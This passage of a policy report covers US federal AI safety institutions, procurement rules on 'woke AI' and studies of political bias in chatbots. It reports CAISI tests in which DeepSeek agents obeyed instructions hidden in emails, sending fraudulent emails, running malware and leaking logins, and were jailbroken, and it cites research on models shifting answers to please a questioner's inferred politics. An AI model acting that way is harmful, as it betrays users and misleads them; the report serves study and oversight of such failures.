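Several of these supporters were willing to change the name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, planned a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and Young said he would accept a new name to address others' concerns. But a spokesman for Cruz told Axios that Senate Commerce Republicans saw AISI as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". Dropping the word "safety" may therefore have helped the institute survive.

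Britain had already made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had stopped monitoring social risks such as misinformation and bias, and that it no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok".

### New terms for research partners

AISI's consortium had brought in more than 280 organisations to work on ways of measuring AI. Each had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. In early March 2025, while AISI's staff waited to hear about their jobs, NIST sent members an updated agreement. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, it instructed them to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had encouraged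 technical work to find and correct discrimination based on gender, race, age or economic inequality.

In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) described this kind of change as Trump's directive against "ideological bias" beginning to reach government scientists and their partners. The change would have affected some researchers much more than others. A biologist who measures whether a model helps with pathogens can call the work "security", but a statistician who measures whether a model marks down older job applicants has no substitute term, because the work is about discrimination. In the reported instructions, NIST also told its partners to avoid "AI safety", the usual term for the biologist's work, even though the government still wanted that research.

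The consortium then went quiet. At a meeting in December 2024, according to NIST, members had presented research on evaluating chemical and biological misuse and protecting models against people who try to defeat their safeguards. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called NIST's announcement of 29 May 2026 the first news of the group "in some time" and noted that the agency had not published records of the group's meetings or accomplishments. In that announcement, NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and said it was "restarting" the task group on chemical and biological security. NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest in August 2026.

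At least one piece of severe-risk work lapsed, since the group has stopped and needs restarting. The cause is uncertain. The new terms may have put members off, NIST may have lacked the staff and a director to run a group of 280 organisations, or it may have moved the chemical and biological work into CAISI, away from outsiders. Whatever the reason, cooperation with independent researchers suffered on a subject that Lutnick had named as a priority.

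### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's most prominent work of 2025 was its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had become popular around the world. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

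The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, performed similarly to V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average.

Two other tests dealt with safeguards. An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out tasks, such as answering someone's email. If a stranger emails it hidden instructions, a poorly protected agent may follow them instead of the user's. CAISI staged such attacks in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent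 emails, ran malware or handed over the user's login details.

CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its training to refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI counted these answers as security failures. Almost four months after Lutnick's statement, and despite the administration's complaints about censorship, his department was advertising American models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests as an advantage over a foreign competitor.

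The evaluation also measured censorship. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did, but the rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that V3.1 matched the party's narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers to these questions and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. iHLS, a security news site, nonetheless wrote that DeepSeek's answers "consistently" reflected those narratives.

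In November, CAISI applied an expanded version of the test to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when answering a question from the set. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. NIST warned against comparing these scores with the September figures, because CAISI had added questions and talking points. NIST also called the results censorship rates, although the score measures agreement with talking points, and a model could censor a topic by refusing to discuss it, as with a massacre, without agreeing with any of them.

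Someone in the government had to decide which claims about Chinese history are "inaccurate and misleading". Republicans had strongly objected when Biden's officials made similar judgements about social media posts. The important difference is that CAISI published scores and asked nobody to take anything down. But the test shows the administration thought a federal agency could fairly judge the truth of political answers, at least when a foreign government had shaped them.

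CAISI was not a neutral judge, since its mandate includes promoting American interests abroad and Lutnick used its results to declare that "American AI dominates". According to iHLS, NIST itself described the findings as preliminary and limited to its test conditions. The detailed scores that NIST published with the Kimi evaluation are more balanced than Lutnick's summary. GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent on the hacking test Cybench, against 40 for DeepSeek's V3.1, but the two were almost level on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, at 89.8 and 89.0. Kimi scored highest on one of the two mathematics tests. When CAISI evaluated a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, NIST stated that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which answers the suspicion that it might pick tests to suit American companies.

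The DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations assessed Chinese models and used American models mainly for comparison. CAISI may well have tested unreleased American models without publishing the results, since developers who volunteer a model expect confidentiality. But in 2025, outsiders had much more public evidence about severe risks from DeepSeek than from the American models they were more likely to use.

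### The AI Action Plan

The evaluation partly carried out instructions in the AI action plan, which Trump ordered in January 2025 and the White House published on 23 July. The plan's recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), never use the phrase "AI safety", but they include a substantial programme of work on severe risks.

The best-known deletion comes under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", where the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance of 2023. Under the same heading, it told CAISI to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and called for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free from "top-down ideological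 bias". Trump turned this last demand into a procurement order.

Elsewhere, the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal funds. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to see whether any had unduly burdened AI innovation.

None of the three subjects that NIST had to remove is a severe risk, and NIST could delete all three without changing its narrow definition of a safe system. The effect on fairness is less clear. The framework lists "fair" as a trait of trustworthy AI, and the White House did not explain whether a warning about biased hiring software counted as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion.

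It is unclear whether NIST made the revision. When NIST relaunched its consortium in May 2026, it cited the action plan as a reason for the new name and goals but did not mention a revised framework. It also announced a task group that would work with IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services, on "misinformation", biased models and leaks of sensitive information. Ten months after the White House sought to remove "misinformation" from one NIST document, the agency was still using the word, for a purpose that intelligence analysts supported.

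The plan proposed research on topics familiar from AI safety work under Biden. It said that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It called for a technology programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), control (keeping a system within the limits that people set for it) and robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). The plan justified this work on military grounds, saying that commanders cannot rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict, especially "where lives are at stake".

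The White House also wanted what it called an evaluations ecosystem. NIST and CAISI would publish guidelines to help agencies test AI for their own uses, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would invest in secure places to test new systems. CAISI would also lead tests, in partnership with developers, of whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House expected dangers to appear first in American models, because those were the most advanced, and to reach adversaries soon afterwards. That is a good reason to test American models early, and it doesn't depend on distrusting American companies.

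The biosecurity section was stricter. A person who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still needs physical genetic material, and many laboratories order theirs from companies that manufacture it. The White House said every institution with federal research funding should have to use suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers. It wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share data, so that a customer rejected by one company could not go to another. AI might increase the risk of someone making such a virus, but the White House proposed no comparable duty for AI developers and left the testing of the AI itself to partnership.

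Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* praised the plan's provisions that would increase oversight and reduce risks, and described many of them as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. The Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for more interpretability research, welcomed proposals similar to its own.

However, these were "recommended policy actions" and the White House attached no funding to them, so agencies would have to find money in their existing budgets or ask Congress. The White House recommended recruiting leading AI researchers to CAISI and NIST five months after NIST's newest employees had expected to be fired.

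### Did the word matter?

Some people in government and industry could reasonably think that severe-risk work survived in 2025 under the name of national security, and perhaps benefited from the change. Officials had grouped work on weapons, offensive content and discrimination together since at least 2023, so opponents of one kind could attack all three. Once Commerce had separated out cyberattacks and weapons, Republicans who disliked "AI safety" could support the tests without embarrassment. On this view, the word "safety" was a liability, and dropping it did little harm. CAISI remained industry's point of contact, and the July plan gave it a long list of duties.

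The opposing argument begins with risks that fit badly under national security, most clearly loss of human control. The July plan recommended research on control, but its list of dangers to test for did not include a model that deceives its operators or copies itself. Lutnick's insistence on demonstrable risks makes that omission worse, because nobody can demonstrate that a future model will escape human control in the way a tester can demonstrate that a model writes working malware. If the government waits for proof, the tests will come too late to be of use. Lutnick could reply that an agency with a tiny budget has to start with dangers it can measure. That is sensible, but it only justifies studying loss of control later or more cheaply, and he did not mention loss of control at all.

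CAISI's duties also conflicted. It had to find faults in American models while promoting American AI and fighting foreign rules that might require developers to fix such faults. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* argued that CAISI seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, and that its mandate cast doubt on the international network of safety institutes. Its author conceded that AISI had also served American dominance. The network continued, and NIST lists a paper from it on good practice in measuring AI, but by then it had, like CAISI, dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

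A more practical objection is that neither AISI nor CAISI could compel a developer to hand over a model, so both relied on companies believing that the government valued their cooperation. In February a former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might be harmless in the short term, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models could do would be dangerous later. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued in March that governments have a responsibility to give AI companies the right financial incentives, and that rushing out models without proper review would scare customers away. A company that spends weeks testing a model before release gets less credit for that work if the responsible cabinet secretary has just described national security standards as a cover for censorship.

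The evidence better fits a narrowing of federal safety work than its abandonment or a mere change of name. Commerce dropped fairness and most work on harmful content, kept tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gave loss of control no clear place. Most of the evidence for continuity consists of mandates and recommendations, which are easy to write. The lapse of the consortium's chemical and biological group is evidence against continuity because it was an actual interruption, although nobody has shown that the change of vocabulary caused it.

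For a developer deciding which safeguards to keep, the DeepSeek evaluation was a more useful guide than Lutnick's statement. It gave American companies a reason to keep training their models to refuse malicious requests, because a federal agency had measured those refusals and told customers that they made American products better. It gave them no similar reason to check whether a model treats job applicants fairly or behaves differently when it isn't being monitored.

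## What does the order against "woke AI" require of a seller?

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI action plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). The order turned the plan's call for neutral language models into an instruction to federal agencies. It does not regulate AI companies directly, so a company that sells nothing to the government has no duties under it. Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, explained the order to them in December 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, drafted a contract clause in 2026 and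 then rewrote it.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture. Its system instructions tell the model not to write persuasive material for any political party. When an official preparing for a hearing asks for the best case for each party's farm policy, the model declines both. The company has also trained the model to refuse advice on making viruses more contagious, and it runs a separate filter that blocks such advice. A veterinary researcher at the department who studies these viruses asks for that advice and is refused. The official's and the researcher's requests are lawful, and the refusals are the company's own choice.

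### The order's two principles

Trump described diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. His definition of DEI includes conduct that almost any buyer would reject, such as distorting facts about race or sex, but also the mere "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and critical race theory.

He gave three examples without naming a company. One model, apparently Google's Gemini, had drawn a pope, Vikings and the country's founders with the wrong race or sex. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but had made them for other races. The third example was a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two examples are about images, although the order applies only to language models. None is about a refusal to help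 with weapons or cyberattacks.

Agency heads may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and express uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

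That exception is wide. It covers a one-sided speech that an official asks for, and any slant that the company tells users about. Trump told OMB to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system instructions, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding its weights where practicable. The principle therefore requires companies to disclose a slant more than to avoid one. The order has no similar exception for truth-seeking, so a company cannot excuse false answers by disclosing them in advance.

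These terms pose little risk to the company in the example. Its model declines to argue for either party, and if anyone doubts that this is neutral, the company can show users the instruction. The company would have a problem if its model would argue for only one party's farm policy, unless it disclosed this. The virus refusal is hard to call a violation of either principle, because the model told the researcher nothing false and the subject isn't partisan. A hostile official could argue that the refusal fails to give priority to scientific inquiry. But Trump used that phrase to describe how a model should answer factual questions, and he did not complain about scientific secrecy.

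Each new contract must require the model to comply with the principles. If the vendor does not fix a violation within a reasonable period and the agency terminates the contract for that reason, the vendor must pay "decommissioning costs". The order does not define or cap these costs. For a chatbot that thousands of employees use every day, they might include removing it from other software, moving records and setting up a replacement. A small vendor could owe more than it had earned from the contract.

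Trump also told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, broadly those that serve intelligence, military command and weapons. The order includes the usual provision that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a rival vendor could not sue under it to have the chatbot removed.

### What agencies must ask for

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December, about three weeks after its 120-day deadline. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to put compliance terms in every new solicitation for a language model. Agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Vought restated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI".

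Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- the model's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises matters such as training, known risks, safeguards and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use justifies it. Vought suggested asking about the kinds of output that moderation and safety filters restrict, and about system instructions on subjects where information is incomplete or open to interpretation. Agencies can also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, what training took place abroad, what a reseller changed in someone else's model, and what the vendor changed to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal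 government. Read literally, that last question covers California's regulations as well as the European Union's.

Safety advocates want much of the same information. AISI's draft guidance of July 2024 had urged developers to disclose their tests and safeguards, and under M-26-04 agencies routinely ask for documents that often describe those tests and safeguards. However, the answers go to the agency, not the public. Vought also told agencies to limit any additional questions to matters directly relevant to the principles, and his question about red-teaming concerns biased output. The Department of Agriculture might learn from a model card that a company had tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but the memorandum gives the department no reason to reject a company that never ran such a test.

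The question about other governments' rules could discourage some safety work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce severe risks. If the company had added its virus filter to comply with that law, it would have to report the filter, just as it would report a change made to comply with a foreign speech rule. An honest answer would not breach the contract, but a company that had watched Vance attack European regulation in Paris might prefer to have nothing to report.

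Under the memorandum, the acceptable use policy would probably mention both of the chatbot's refusals, and the department could ask for the political instruction and a description of the virus filter. Neither refusal is a breach in itself. The company would be at greater risk if it concealed one of them, or if staff complaints showed that the model refused one party's requests more often than the other's.

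Vought allowed for differences between products, noting that truth-seeking would probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that public-facing models might need extra documentation. Agencies do not have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but should check those models before use. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The exemption covers specific systems, not whole departments, so an ordinary office chatbot at the Pentagon still has to comply.

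Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the executive order has no expiry date.

### GSA's ban on refusals

On 6 March 2026, five days before that deadline, GSA released a draft clause that went well beyond the order. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was meant for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies order goods and services on terms GSA has already negotiated. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) dates an earlier version to January.

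The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the vendor or its suppliers. The Pentagon similarly demanded any lawful use in its dispute with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with that company.

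GSA did not define "discretionary policies", but the term most naturally means company rules that no law requires. Both of the chatbot's refusals follow such rules, so both would have become breaches. The ban on refusals did not mention ideology, so it covered even-handed refusals as well as partisan ones. This was the first of the four texts under which refusing to give advice on viruses was clearly a contractual problem.

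The effect would have depended on how the company made its model refuse. GSA added that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. The company would have had to delete its political instruction and switch off its virus filter for the department, but could have kept the refusals its model had learned in training. A company determined to withhold advice on viruses would therefore have had an incentive to rely on training, even though training is less precise than a filter and affects every customer.

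GSA had a reasonable case for the ban. Federal officials answer to Congress and the courts, and a software company has no comparable authority to decide what lawful research a department may do. The veterinary researcher may know far more about the danger than the person who wrote the filter. An agency also cannot plan its work around a tool that may refuse a task for reasons its staff cannot see.

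But the ban covered everyone with access to the system. A model cannot distinguish the researcher from a disgruntled employee or an intruder with a stolen password. Even if the department's purpose is lawful, a particular request may not serve it, and one answer about a virus could do harm that later disciplinary action would not undo. A better rule would have let agencies lift particular restrictions for named staff and projects. GSA's draft left some room for this, because it allowed the parties to revise the licence and the ban when they agreed an individual order, but the vendor would have had to persuade each agency separately.

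Elsewhere in the draft, GSA treated safeguards as valuable. The draft required vendors to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". GSA also reserved the right to run its own automated tests for safety and bias. It apparently wanted to know when a model became less restrained, even though it barred vendors from imposing some restraints themselves.

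The draft was stricter than the order on neutrality too, because it omitted the exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily find out about. It also omitted the period for fixing a problem before the vendor became liable for decommissioning costs. But it only required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles.

Some supporters of the administration's goals also objected. In *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment filed on 20 March, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the clause would undermine its own objectives and Trump's wider AI policy. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of the schedule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

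### What survived in June

GSA published a new version of the clause on 17 June. It narrowed the licence and the kinds of AI covered, but strengthened the duty to be neutral.

| Term | Draft of 6 March 2026 | Draft of 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI capabilities of any kind | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses |
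| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The work that the contract defines |
| Refusals | No refusals based on discretionary policies | Ban removed, according to Pullin and colleagues; retained, according to Letson and colleagues |
| Unbiased AI Principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Duty to "ensure" compliance |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap and no period to fix the problem | Liability only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, with a cap for each contract |
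| Foreign components | Prohibited | Permitted if incidental and free of foreign control |

Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft keeps the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues list the ban among the provisions that GSA left largely unchanged. Three weeks later, Pullin and colleagues compared the two drafts and wrote that both the ban and the phrase "any lawful Government purpose" are gone. Pullin and colleagues are probably right, because the ban was part of the second of four rights under the March licence. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes three rights in the June licence, and they match the first, third and fourth.

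If so, the virus filter is no longer a breach. The June licence covers a model's "commercially available features", so a department that buys the ordinary product gets it with the filter. The clause still overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it, but a ban on advice about viruses would no longer do so. If Letson and colleagues are right, the filter is still a breach.

A vendor must now ensure that its model is neutral, and must not intentionally embed ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other configuration. The prohibition, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes it, has no exception for judgments that the vendor discloses. An instruction to decline both parties' requests should still pass, but the vendor would have to be sure that the model applied it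 equally, and the government can test this at any time with questions it has not shared. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA has to reveal its methods only when it cites bias as the reason for acting against a vendor. They advise contractors to discuss content moderation and safety guardrails with their AI suppliers before GSA finalises the clause.

Vendors objected to the neutrality duty. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, argued that no model can always be truthful and that officials will apply words such as "neutral" inconsistently. Most contractors do not build their own models, so they could be liable for a bias they cannot see or correct. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, asked GSA to describe its tests when it signs a contract. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include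 OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones. However, a developer cannot train its model to pass secret tests while leaving its other answers slanted. GSA could keep the questions secret and still publish the scoring method and the passing mark.

Some data and licensing terms may matter more for severe risks than the neutrality duty does. The June draft calls for controls that stop a vendor's staff from seeing government data during normal operations. This protects confidential work, but developers also use human reviewers to investigate suspicious requests, and the coalition asked whether GSA meant to prohibit review for safety or abuse. The licence also remains irrevocable for the duration of the work, which the Business Software Alliance warned could limit a vendor's ability to suspend a customer for misuse. A company could therefore keep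 its virus filter but find it harder to notice repeated attempts to defeat it, or to cut off the person responsible.

The June draft is a proposal with no effective date, according to GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA wrote that it wanted comments before taking further action, such as formal rulemaking or a "deviation", an authorised departure from the standard purchasing rules. When comments closed on 3 August, vendors were still asking for substantial changes. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence that day but asked GSA to phase the requirements in. Agencies had to follow the executive order and M-26-04 in the meantime, as neither depends on the clause.

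### The government as a customer

The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. An agency can specify a neutral chatbot much as it can specify a fuel-efficient truck, and a company that dislikes the terms can find other customers. When an agency puts a chatbot on its own website, the answers are close to government speech, and the government may choose its own message. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning projects on the condition that they not counsel patients on abortion as a method of family planning.

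The government can also defend vague criteria more easily when it is spending money than when it is punishing someone. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law that required officials to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. A vendor who argued that "ideological dogma" has no clear definition would have a much stronger case against a criminal law than against a purchasing rule.

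But a contract does not let the government control everything a contractor says. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which concerned a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised county officials, the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned a law that offered money to fight HIV abroad only to groups that adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because Congress could decide what its programme would pay for, but could not use the money to control recipients' speech outside it.

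Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the order's principles, and GSA's June draft covers the choice of training data. The order would resemble an ordinary specification if it only required the department's copy to give neutral answers. But developers often train one model for all their customers, so a developer that changed its training to win the contract would also change the answers it gives to newspapers, universities and private users. The developer could argue that the government had used a purchase to alter speech it was not buying.

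The government could answer that a vendor is free to adapt a separate copy of its model for federal users. Vought's memorandum supports this answer because it treats system instructions that a customer can adjust as evidence of compliance. The order's disclosure route also supported it, by letting a developer keep its views if it was open about them. GSA weakened the defence by omitting that route from its March draft. The developer would also have to show that a model's answers are the developer's own protected speech, which is far less clear than it is for a trash hauler's letters to a newspaper.

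Trump's definition of DEI makes the order harder to defend as neutral because it lists only one side's ideas as dogma. Vought's memorandum and GSA's June draft omit the reference to DEI, which helps the government's case, although both documents still implement an order with "woke AI" in its title.

The Business Software Alliance argues that GSA's clause also conflicts with a statutory preference for buying commercial products on commercial terms. It quotes a letter of 11 June in which Republican Senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd objected that the clause made prime contractors liable for AI suppliers with no direct federal contract. The senators cited a 2026 limit on what the Pentagon can require in commercial subcontracts. As the alliance concedes, that limit does not bind GSA, so it is better evidence of what Congress wants than of a legal defect in the clause.

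### False claims and lost sales

Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". His stated purpose was to help agencies terminate a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. He did not mention the False Claims Act, but the wording also matters under that law. The government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who discovers the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

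The falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that how the government labels a requirement is relevant but does not settle the question. A court would also ask whether the requirement mattered to the agency in practice, for example whether it kept paying vendors it knew had broken the same rule.

A promise that a model is neutral would be a weak basis for such a case, because honest people disagree about what neutrality means. Factual statements are riskier. If the company falsely told the Department of Agriculture that it had given its model no political instructions, or reported good results on a bias test and left out the bad ones, an engineer could prove it from internal records. This gives companies a reason not to test for bias, since a company that never tests has no bad results to conceal.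 Agencies can reduce this incentive by asking every vendor for test results and treating a blank answer as a reason for concern.

The same law could protect a safeguard against severe risks. If the company's model card describes a virus filter and the company later removes the filter without telling the department, the card is no longer true. GSA has proposed requiring companies to report weaker guardrails, which would make a failure to tell the department harder to excuse. A company that wanted to loosen its safeguards to please officials would therefore have to do so openly.

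An agency can penalise a vendor without suing it or even accusing it of bias. Vought allowed agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, provided that the solicitation includes relevant criteria. A department that wants fewer refusals could make that one of its criteria and choose another company. There would be no contract to terminate and no decommissioning costs to recover, so the decision would not appear in any record of the order's enforcement.

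## Were the models politically biased, and did companies change them?

Trump's complaint about biased chatbots had some basis. When researchers asked the leading models political questions in 2025 and 2026, most of the answers leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans noticed. But the lean was usually modest and varied by subject, and a model that looked partisan on one test could look balanced on another. Most of the companies had begun changing how their models handle politics before Trump signed the order on "woke AI" in July 2025.

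### One request about two religions

Researchers measure political slant in four main ways. They give a model a questionnaire and place its answers on a left-right scale, compare its responses to pairs of requests that differ only in viewpoint, ask people with different politics to rate its writing, or count how often it refuses requests from each side.

These methods can give different results for the same answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same request to criticise two religions. For Christianity, the model wrote ten criticisms, each with its own heading, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to colonialism, and blamed most of the problems on the religion and its institutions. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion. It offered five narrower criticisms as a sample, blamed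 the problems on particular laws, movements and interpretations, and added that nearly two billion Muslims hold widely varying beliefs.

Anyone who reads the two answers together can see the difference in treatment. A multiple-choice questionnaire would miss it, because a model that only picks options can't argue harder for one side. Someone who read only the answer about Islam might rate it careful and fair. A count of refusals would depend on whether the researcher treats a partial answer as a refusal.

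Paired requests have a weakness too, because somebody must decide which subjects are opposites. Phan and colleagues class Islam as a left-coded topic and Christianity as a right-coded one. OpenAI could argue that extra caution is reasonable for a religious minority because abuse does it more harm, but that is a political judgment, and conservatives could fairly object to it. Pairs also work badly when one side is factually wrong. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and do not cause autism would be even-handed, but its argument that they do would be false.

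The researchers tested 50 such pairs of topics, with several wordings of each request. One judge, a language model, scored how similarly each model framed the two sides. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, did best among the leading commercial models with 47 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent. These scores show unequal treatment but not which side benefited. A second judge scored how fully each answer met the request. The researchers call this "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages the answers' separate scores, so a model that refused both sides equally would do badly.

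### How a model answers a self-described Republican

Questionnaires produce the most consistent evidence of a left lean. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The longest had 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 per cent of these questions, depending on the model, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 that most divided the parties.

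Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence to each of the 500 most divisive questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." This reduced the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93 per cent. The models had less room to move left, but this only partly explains why that shift was smaller.

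The researchers also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. Even when the questioner had revealed nothing, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. In a separate test, they usually guessed that the questioner was a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a questionnaire partly measures a model's guess about who is asking. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own guesses may not describe what produces its answers. The shift in the models' answers is harder to dismiss, because it occurred in all six models and the questions did not change.

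This complicates the charge that developers have given chatbots a fixed ideology. It also suggests a problem for a government buyer. Two officials could ask the same chatbot about the same policy and get opposite advice because one had mentioned voting Republican. The order's neutrality principle might permit this, because it makes an exception for judgments that the user prompts.

### What readers of each party thought

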